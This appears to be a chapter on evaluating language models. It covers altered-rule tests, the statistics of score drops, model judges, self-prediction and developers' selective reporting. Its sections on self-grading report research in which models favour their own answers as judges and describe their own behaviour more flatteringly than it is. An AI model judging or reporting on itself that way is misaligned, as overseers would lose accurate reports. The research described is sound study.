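An *altered-rule test* changes one rule of a familiar task so that the remembered answer is wrong. In ordinary arithmetic, which uses base 10, a column carries when it reaches ten. In base 9 it carries at nine, and there is no digit 9. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, one starts with 7 + 5, which is twelve, or one nine and three left over, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The next column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. A model that adds in base 10 instead will answer 62.

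Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the rules of 11 tasks. Their arithmetic test is close to the one that Nostalgebraist had proposed for GPT-3. They gave four models 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases and asked them to think step by step. To check that a model understood the base, they also asked it for the next whole number after a given one. In base 9, for example, the number after 18 is 20. These are GPT-4's results:

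| Base | Next number correct | Sums correct, no examples | Sums correct, 1 example | Sums correct, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 48.1% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 25.7% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 74.0% | 49.1% | 88.7% |

Without examples, GPT-4's score fell by 60 points between base 10 and base 9. Misunderstanding the base can explain only a small part of this drop, since GPT-4 passed the check 90% of the time. Greater difficulty may explain some of it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that answers in base 9 are slightly longer on average and that base 11 needs an extra digit. But base 16 needs six extra digits, and GPT-4 did much better in it than in base 9. Programmers often use base 16 and hardly ever use base 9, so familiarity probably helped.

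The drop looks less serious in the columns with examples. A single example almost closed the gap for base 8, and 16 examples reduced the gap for base 9 from 60 points to about 12. Wu and colleagues stress that the remaining gap was levelling off and that more examples would probably not remove it. Still, with 16 examples GPT-4 could do most of the base-9 sums it had seemed unable to do, so a test without examples would have greatly underestimated it. One example made GPT-4 worse in bases 11 and 16, perhaps because these bases use letters as digits.

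Other tasks showed the same pattern. In one, the model had to say whether the opening moves of a chess game were legal. GPT-4 got 88% right with the normal starting position and 54% when the knights and bishops had swapped places. Guessing would give 50%. The model always named the new starting squares correctly, so it had read the altered rule but couldn't apply it.

The task closest to pure language was to find the main subject and verb of an English sentence whose words were in an unusual order. GPT-4's score fell from 76% to between 66% and 70%, depending on the order. With 100 sentences in each order, a drop of that size could be due to chance. But when GPT-4 answered without writing out its reasoning, its score fell from 88% to between 63% and 68%, a drop that is harder to dismiss as chance.

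Models that did better on the ordinary tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite, and that ordinary scores are still useful. A repeat of the base-9 test should leave out sums such as 12 + 34, which comes to 46 in both base 9 and base 10, because a model can get them right while ignoring the altered rule.

### Whether a drop could be chance

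Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 original problems and 80 of their 100 altered twins. The drop is 10 points. If the tester treats the two sets as independent samples, the standard error of the drop, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the true drop could be anywhere from about 0 to 20 points.

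This calculation ignores the fact that each altered problem has a twin. Some problems are easy in both forms and some are hard in both, and neither kind tells us whether the alteration matters. Suppose the pairs turn out like this:

| | Altered form solved | Altered form failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Original solved** | 78 | 12 |
| **Original failed** | 2 | 8 |

The model solved 12 problems only in the original form and 2 only in the altered form. The standard error is now

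√(12 + 2 − (12 − 2)² / 100) / 100 = 0.036

and the interval is about 3 to 17 points. If the alteration made no difference, each of those 14 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split as uneven as 12 to 2 would then happen only about 1.3% of the time.

Pairing doesn't always narrow the interval. If the model had solved 20 problems only in the original form and 10 only in the altered form, its two scores would still be 90 and 80, but the interval would be about −1 to 21. A reader who sees only the two scores can't tell these cases apart, so testers should publish all four counts. A narrow interval shows that the drop is real, but the tester still has to find its cause.

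### Changed names, numbers and clauses

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models on altered versions of GSM8K's school word problems. It turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same steps. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than on a typical altered set, though the gap was negligible for some, including GPT-4o. Changing the names made less difference than changing the numbers. The paper suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

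Mirzadeh and colleagues also noted how much scores varied between the 50 altered sets, with the best and worst more than 12 points apart for Gemma2-9B and about 15 points apart for Phi-3.5-mini. Variation of this size is not surprising. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on a set of 100 has a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets will typically be about 18 points apart. They reply that a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary like this when only the names changed. That is a fair complaint about reliability, but an average score of 80% already shows that the model makes mistakes, and the variation adds little further evidence.

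In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main experiment with 20 of the open models. They point out that 50 versions of one problem template are not 50 independent tests. If a model got either all 50 versions of each problem right or all 50 wrong, its 5,000 answers would contain no more information than 100. They therefore used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty, and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates rather than single answers. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The other 12 may still have been affected, because a test based on 100 templates can easily miss a drop of a few points.

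Długosz and colleagues also found that the altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although the designers had tried to keep them similar. To measure this, they added up the logarithms of the numbers in each problem:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

A problem containing 16, 3 and 4 has a γ of 2.3, while the same problem with 347, 89 and 53 has a γ of 6.2. After adjustment for γ, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Those models may have had more trouble with the arithmetic than with the reasoning.

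The prompt also affected the result. Długosz and colleagues tried four other prompts, two that presented the solved examples differently and two that asked for a short program instead of a worked answer. In five of the eight models, the change in score was not significant with any of these prompts. So the original result holds for some models under some conditions, but it does not support a general claim that language models can't reason.

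The drop in scores in another experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues is harder to explain by larger numbers. They added a clause that sounds relevant to the problem but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and the much smaller Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model tested scored lower, one by more than 65%. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, generally didn't help.

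The extra clause does add a task demand, because the solver has to decide whether small kiwis count. Nearly every number in a school problem is there to be used, so some pupils would probably subtract the five too. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test pupils, so we don't know how many would.

### Consistency in newer models

All those models date from 2024 or earlier. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 much newer models on problems that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule for editing text. The test has 136 families of prompts, each made up of an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change details of a picture without making the task harder.

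Each model answered every prompt six times. The score on one try is the share of all answers that were correct. The consistency score estimates how often a model would get all four prompts in a family right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. If c of the six answers to a prompt are correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. This is 1 if all six answers are correct, 1/3 if five are and 1/15 if four are. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four prompts, so one wrong answer out of 24 reduces it from 1 to 1/3.

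| Model | One try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Unlike the drop in base 9, this one would occur even if the variants were no harder than the original problems. A model that gets each answer right 97.8% of the time, independently of the others, would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time (0.978^16). GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than 70% because its errors were concentrated in a few prompts.

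The variants were about as easy for the models as the originals. In the 12 best models, consistency on the originals and on the variants differed by at most 4.5 points. The originals were also unfamiliar, since Kelly and colleagues wrote them for this test. The result is therefore good evidence about reliability, which matters to anyone who uses a model for thousands of routine tasks, but weak evidence about memorisation.

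One of the study's findings does bear on memorisation. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of responding to the changed detail. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition was different. Altered-rule tests are meant to detect this mistake, and new models still make it. But it occurred in less than 1% of all answers, even though the study used only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed.

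Misreading pictures was a much bigger problem, accounting for 73% of wrong answers. On text-only families, the nine best models had consistency scores of 83% to 97%. These scores are a better guide than the overall ones to how well a model handles reworded text.

These results don't show that the best models are less consistent than people on such tasks, because nobody has measured how consistent people are on this test. Four people each tried the 136 original prompts once, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. At that rate, someone whose errors were independent would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. People's errors probably cluster too, so the true figure could be much higher.

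### Unfamiliar chess positions

Chess allows a tester to vary familiarity by degrees. Outsiders can't search most developers' training data, but they can look up how often a position has occurred in published games. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in three kinds of position, with 500 of each:

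- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- Less familiar positions came from ten random legal moves by each side and did not appear in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions had the kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

They recorded how good the moves were, but also how often they were illegal:

| Model | Familiar | Less familiar | Unfamiliar |
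|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

(The GPT-5 rows count moves that the model gave by their start and end squares, and the other rows count moves in ordinary chess notation.)

Pleiss and colleagues consider illegal moves stronger evidence than weak moves. A good move may be harder to find in an unfamiliar position, but the rules are the same. Someone who knows them might take longer to move but shouldn't break them more often.

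However, the unfamiliar positions also differ in a way that makes legal moves harder to find. In 54% of them, the player to move is in check, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check has to move the king to safety, block the attack or capture the attacking piece, so most moves that would normally be legal are not. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 gave an illegal move in 22% of the unfamiliar positions with a check and in only 0.9% of those without one, so it applied the other rules almost perfectly on boards unlike any in real games. A competent player would notice a check, so this is still a weakness, but a much narrower one than a general failure to apply rules in new situations.

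Check explains less of the drop in models that did little or no reasoning. Even when no check was involved, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 33% in less familiar positions to 52% in unfamiliar ones. So the result depends heavily on whether the model can work through the problem before answering, as results on long sums also did.

The limit on reply length also contributed to Claude Opus 4.6's score. Pleiss and colleagues asked for a move and a short explanation, and cut replies off at 1,024 tokens. In 40% of the unfamiliar positions, the model started reasoning at length and hit the limit. They counted a reply as illegal if it stopped before giving a legal move. Among the replies that finished, 54% of moves were illegal, compared with 72% overall. The positions where the model ran out of room may have been the hardest ones, so neither figure cleanly measures how well it knows the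 rules.

### Controlling for difficulty

A tester can reduce these doubts by matching the familiar and altered items for difficulty. Pleiss and colleagues suggest using rare positions that could arise in a real game and match the familiar ones in material and number of legal moves. The two groups should also have the same share of checks. For base-9 sums, the tester could choose base-10 sums with the same number of carries and answers of the same length. If the drop disappears after matching, it is no longer evidence of memorisation.

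Testers often find it hard to know in advance what makes a problem difficult, but they can check by giving both versions to people. In the example above, the model's score fell from 90 to 80. Suppose people's average falls from 85 to 75 on the same problems. The alteration then lowers people's scores as much as the model's, and the tester has no reason to think that the model depends more on familiar material than people do. If people's average falls only from 85 to 84, 9 points of the model's drop remain unexplained.

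Those 9 points are more uncertain than the model's own drop because the human result also has a margin of error. If the standard errors are 3.6 points for the model's drop and 3 for people's, the standard error of the difference is √(3.6² + 3²), or about 4.7. The interval for the extra drop is then about 0 to 18 points. A tester planning this comparison will usually need more than 100 pairs.

Lewis and Mitchell's experiment with made-up alphabets, described earlier, included this control. On the simplest problems, the unfamiliar alphabets lowered the models' scores but not people's, so the alphabets weren't simply harder for everyone. Wu and colleagues didn't test people, but they supposed that people might do worse than usual in base 9 under time pressure and could manage with enough time. A fair comparison should therefore give people time to think and let the model write out its working.

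Testers shouldn't assume that people would get everything right. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that people agreed with the official answers on nine benchmarks only 69.7% of the time on average, though some of the answer keys may be wrong. Asking the same question twice also helps show whether mistakes are consistent or random. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes giving 70 people a second attempt at everyday reasoning questions they had got wrong. Their answers were moderately consistent, so the mistakes were not all random. The same check works for models. A model that makes the same mistake every time has probably learned the wrong rule, while one that makes it occasionally has probably learned the right rule but applies it unreliably.

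A human control can keep a tester from mistaking an ordinary effect of difficulty or unfamiliarity for a special defect of language models. It can't prove that a model reasons. If people and a model both do worse in base 9, both may be relying on habits formed in base 10.

### What a success can establish

Barman and colleagues argue that no finite test can establish that a model has learned the rule, even if its score doesn't drop on altered problems. They rely on the "quus" puzzle described earlier, in which an operation matches addition only for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

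Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic says the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant quus. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125 under ordinary addition. But the person's past use of "plus" fits both operations, so the sceptic asks what in that use shows that they meant addition.

One could reply that the person has a disposition to add, which would have produced 125 all along. But the evidence for that disposition is the same past sums, so the sceptic can ask how we know it isn't a disposition to "quadd". Barman and colleagues apply this argument to language models. A model trains on a finite set of examples, and a test on unfamiliar material only adds more cases. They also reject an appeal to the model's architecture. Models of this type can in principle carry out any computable procedure,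 but that doesn't show which one a particular model has learned.

Barman and colleagues trained several small models to add numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer ones. In some versions, they helped the model by adding information about each number's value or by labelling each digit with its column.

| Model and longest numbers in training | Help | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
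|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | None | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | Number values | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | None | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Number values | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Column labels | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Without help, both models failed almost completely as soon as the numbers were longer than those in training. They behaved rather as if they had learned a kind of quus that departs from addition at 15 or 20 digits. Column labels don't tell a model how to carry, yet with them Qwen3-0.6B got a third of the longest sums right, so much of its failure must have come from losing track of the columns. The results show that success at trained lengths can be badly misleading, but they come from small models, and the leading ones now handle far longer sums.

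Barman and colleagues also tested *abstraction*, by which they mean finding the general formula behind a particular problem. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply its own formula to a new problem with the same structure, about a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. On 214 such pairs, Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% of the new problems directly and Qwen3-8B solved 90.2%. When they had to write and use a formula first, they solved 86.9% and 72.0%. Two models with nearly equal scores can differ a lot in how well they state and reuse a method.

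The scores fell much further when the new problems used larger numbers. Qwen3-32B had written the correct formula for 191 problems. It got the right result for 181 of them with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the larger ones. Barman and colleagues treat this as a failure to apply a rule to new values. The model could also have multiplied incorrectly, a difficulty that larger numbers may also have caused in *GSM-Symbolic*. Giving the model a calculator for the last step would help to distinguish between these explanations.

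In a third experiment, the researchers gave models a written procedure for adding one column at a time and asked them to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. As with the Tower of Hanoi, a steady rate of slips would produce much of this drop without the rule breaking down. At that rate, the model would get 48% of the 35-digit sums right (0.9^7). Llama-3.1-70B's scores don't fit this explanation, because they fell from 82% to zero and a steady rate would leave about 25%.

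Qwen3-32B got 90 five-digit sums right, but its record of the procedure was fully correct for only 24 of them. For the other 66, it either reached the answer in some other way or made mistakes in the record that didn't affect the total. Those correct answers therefore don't show that the model followed the rule it had been given.

One objection to the broader argument is that we judge people's competence on finite evidence too. A teacher who has marked 50 of a pupil's sums says that the pupil can add, without testing every possible sum. If the quus argument shows that a model hasn't learned addition, it shows the same about every pupil.

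Barman and colleagues discuss Kripke's own reply to the sceptic, which is that an answer counts as correct because it survives correction by a community. They see a difference here between people and models, because a pupil who answered 5 would be corrected and have to change, whereas a benchmark is a fixed record of past judgements. This is a reasonable criticism of benchmarks, but a less convincing way to distinguish people from models. Users and developers correct models too, and a pupil gets no more correction during an exam than a model does during a benchmark test. And as Barman and colleagues accept, a community's corrections settle which answers are right but do not show what ability produces them.

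The sceptic's argument is therefore a good reason not to say that a test has proved a model follows a rule, but it gives little reason to think that models are worse off than people. In practice, a tester doesn't have to rule out every imaginable alternative to addition. One correct sum with a number above 57 rules out Kripke's version of quus. Correct answers to sums longer than those in training rule out a break at that length, and correct answers in base 9 rule out recall of base-10 answers. Sums with runs of columns that each add up to 9 can expose the fault in Rivadeneira Quintero's hand-built models, a fault that 3,000 random sums did not reveal.

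## What goes wrong when models or their developers grade themselves

Testers often use a language model to mark answers that a simple program can't, such as essays and medical advice, and sometimes the same model wrote the answers. They may also ask a model to describe its own behaviour, or rely on scores its developer published. These kinds of self-evaluation go wrong for different reasons and need different checks.

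### Models as judges

A model judge may pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or check one against a list of yes-or-no criteria, called a *rubric*. The main attraction is low cost. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports spending $77.81 to have models score answers and estimates that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found this bias in leading models of the time, and it was stronger in those better at recognising their own writing.

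A model judging answers isn't necessarily biased if it usually prefers its own, because its own may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore used problems with known solutions. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but they were often right to. The preference was harmful when a model chose its own wrong answer over a correct one.

Even those cases don't prove self-preference. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the correct solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. They then calculated

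self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the other model's wrong answer)

where each wrong answer competes with the same correct one. On MMLU, the general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers 62% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time, so 19 points of self-preference remained. Llama 3.1 8B picked its own 35.5% of the time and other models' 35.2%, so it was a poor judge but hardly a biased one. Across all their experiments, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported.

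Newer models still favour their own answers to open-ended questions. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. To allow for quality, the researchers kept the answer fixed and changed only the judge:

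D = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and its author places it third, D is 2. D averaged 1.22 places and ranged from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Counting wins alone would have given a different impression of each model's bias. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of competing ones, but the other judges ranked them even lower. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own above 99.4% of competing answers, and most of that was deserved, since its answers came first overall. Its low D of 0.97 doesn't show that it was less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other judges already placed its answers about second on average, so it could hardly have moved them up by more than one place.

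Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to reduce models' preference for their own answers. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so the judges are probably responding to style or content. A model that favours long, cautious answers will tend both to write them and to rank them highly, even if it has no preference for its own work. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so models that ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did may sometimes have been right. Whatever the cause, models are hard to compare when the ranking depends on which one does the judging.

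### Marking against a rubric

Clear yes-or-no criteria might seem to leave little room for preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models that acted as both authors and judges. In two of their three tests, a program could check every criterion, such as whether a text contained no commas or whether a piece of code gave the right output. They looked at criteria that an answer had failed, counted how often the judge wrongly passed them, and calculated

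ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5. These are the results for six of the judges:

| Judge | Following instructions | Writing code | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
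| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

The results for following instructions are weak evidence, because only two of the 12 ratios differed significantly from 1. GPT-5's ratio of 20 for code is much less likely to be due to chance. Difficulty could explain part of that ratio, since a model that codes well fails mostly on hard problems, where mistakes are difficult to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the answers by how hard they were to judge, and GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 or 15 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a judge can have a very high ratio without making many mistakes overall.

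Some judges were stricter with their own answers than with those of other models. On medical advice, Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed its own failures 0.71 times as often as those of unrelated models, and Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5 also had ratios below 1. The answer key for this test was less certain. It was the majority verdict of five large models, because no program can check qualities such as clear wording. The researchers think this understates self-preference, because the five included every model family in the study.

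GPT-5 gave its own medical answers a bonus of roughly 4 points out of 100, after adjusting for its overall strictness. That could easily change the order of two closely matched models. On the instruction test, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. Dropping the criteria on which judges often disagreed also helped.

### Why a second model is only partly independent

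Using another company's model as the judge avoids direct self-grading, but it helps less than one might expect because different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while choosing randomly among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

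A judge that shares mistakes with the models it grades tends to overrate weaker models and underrate stronger ones. Suppose a judge would get 80 of 100 questions right and accepts another model's answer only when it matches its own. A weaker model gets 60 right, all among the judge's 80. Both are wrong on the 20 questions the judge misses, and if they give the same wrong answer to 12 of them, the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60. A stronger model gets 95 right, including the judge's 80. The judge rejects the other 15 correct answers, and if it accepts 3 of the 5 wrong ones, the stronger model scores 83. The gap between the two models shrinks from 35 points to 11. Kim and colleagues found both effects in their data, and judges especially overrated weaker models from their own company.

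A panel of judges has the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompt styles each. With a correlation of 0.21, they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right at least 91% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, because accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong key.

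Adding five weaker open models and three Gemini models to those three increased the panel's effective number of independent judges to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the original three, so a more independent panel can be less accurate.

Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automatic grader, and found that language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

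Counting every vote as separate evidence can also make a chance difference between two systems look real. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference was statistically significant when they counted each vote separately but not when they counted each question once. They recommend having people mark a small sample of answers to check how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share.

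### Asking a model about itself

Asking a model what it can do or how it would behave takes even less effort than testing it. As noted earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly described how it adds. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) checked on a larger scale whether models can predict their own behaviour. It used nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, and nine tests of things such as accuracy, discrimination and lying under pressure.

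In one test, a model answered a question correctly and the user then objected. The researchers measured how often each model abandoned its correct answer in each academic subject, and asked the model to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. They also made predictions without asking the model about itself:

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
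|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, given the test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's answers about itself were no better than its answers about AI agents in general, and that other models' self-descriptions matched it at least as well as its own did. They conclude that the models mostly describe how AI assistants tend to behave.

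The models mostly found the same subjects hard, so they had almost nothing individual to report about their accuracy. On tests of whether an agent keeps to a policy, almost all the reliable variation was specific to each model, yet the models still predicted themselves poorly. That result is less conclusive than it looks, because they saw only the opening of each task and may have had trouble predicting the rest.

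A model's description of itself correlated at only 0.06 with its actual accuracy across subjects, while other models' measured accuracy correlated at 0.83. A tester who wants to find a model's weak subjects would therefore learn more from another model's scores than from asking the model itself.

The models also predicted better behavior from themselves than from a generic agent. On the six tests where a high rate was harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower on average. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to an objection, although it sometimes did.

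Larger models did not do detectably better, but the study can't rule out a small improvement. Training models on records of their own behaviour helped with narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so a model's answers partly described how it behaved before the training. Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring behaviour directly where possible. Otherwise, they suggest measuring a similar model, or asking the model about AI agents in general, which gives answers that are equally accurate and less flattering.

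### When developers test their own models

Developers have good reasons to test their own models. They can test a model halfway through training, when outsiders don't have access to it, and fix faults before release. They can search the training data for test items and read the probabilities that users of many commercial models can't see. They also know which prompts and settings suit the model, whereas an outsider with little experience of it could easily publish a score that is too low. GPT-4, for instance, did far better at base-9 sums when the prompt included examples.

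A developer that uses scores to choose between training methods also has every reason to want accurate ones. Published scores are different, because the company benefits if they are high. It doesn't have to falsify anything, since several ordinary choices can raise a score:

- *The prompt.* Commas in the numbers raised GPT-3.5's score on long sums by 22 points.
- *The number of attempts.* A model that solves each problem half the time scores 50% on one attempt. If a problem counts as solved when any of four independent attempts succeeds, the expected score is about 94% (1 − 0.5⁴).
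- *Tools.* A calculator can turn a poor score on long sums into a nearly perfect one.
- *The comparison models.* If a developer tests its own model with commas and copies a rival's score from a test without them, it could report a lead of 22 points over an identical model.
- *The results it publishes.* A developer can run ten benchmarks and report the six on which its model leads.

Readers can allow for these choices only if they know about them. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a short standard form that gives the prompting method and scoring rule for every result, along with any third-party assessments. When they filled in the form for the open model Qwen3-4B-Base, they could give a scoring rule for only five of the model's 11 ability tests.

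*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined how developers compare their models with others, using a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models published from 2020 to 2026. Developers reran all the comparison models under one setup for only 8 of the reports, and copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports for 22. Only 8 reports included any third-party evaluation. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, for instance when a developer can't run the other model, so Türkoğlu asks developers to rerun the comparison models where they can and to say which scores they copied.

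The counts themselves come from model judges. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read every report, Grok 4.7 settled their disagreements, and a program confirmed that the passages they quoted were in the reports. For these three questions, the first two judges agreed on 82% to 93% of reports. No person has checked the coding yet. Earlier GPT, Claude and Grok judges made highly correlated errors, which is a reason not to treat agreement between the current judges as proof that the coding is correct.

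### Publishing the best of several versions

As with the private tests described earlier, a developer that tries many versions of a model and publishes the best score will benefit from luck. A short calculation gives the likely excess. Suppose there are ten equally good versions, and each version's score has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

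1.54 × 2 ≈ 3 points

If the developer publishes only the best score, it will be about 3 points too high. With 27 versions, the excess grows to about 4 points. The developer can avoid this by choosing a version on one set of questions and reporting its score on another, because the luck that got it chosen won't carry over to the new questions.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Chatbot Arena of allowing this kind of selection. On this popular website, people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a chess-style rating for each model. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their contests, not counting ties.

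*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, found that some developers tested many versions privately and published only the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 private versions then made one model public, in second place on the leaderboard. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the highly ranked Llama 4 model was not the one Meta released.

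To show how much luck could affect ratings, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The researchers also simulated entering more versions, but reported the benefit inconsistently. They gave it as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test several versions and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also noted, correctly, that the two copies' margins of error overlapped. Each margin was about 20 points, so a difference of 17 is unremarkable. The experiment still shows that luck alone can move a model several places.

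The operators' other main objection was that the simulated gains depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions differed. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes choosing a better version, which a benchmark should help developers do, from choosing a lucky one. In their own simulation, luck added only about 11 points after tests of 50 versions with 3,000 votes. This fits the arithmetic above if each rating has a standard error of about 5 points, because the highest rating among 50 equally good versions is on average 2.25 standard errors too high. The excess also fades as new votes come in.

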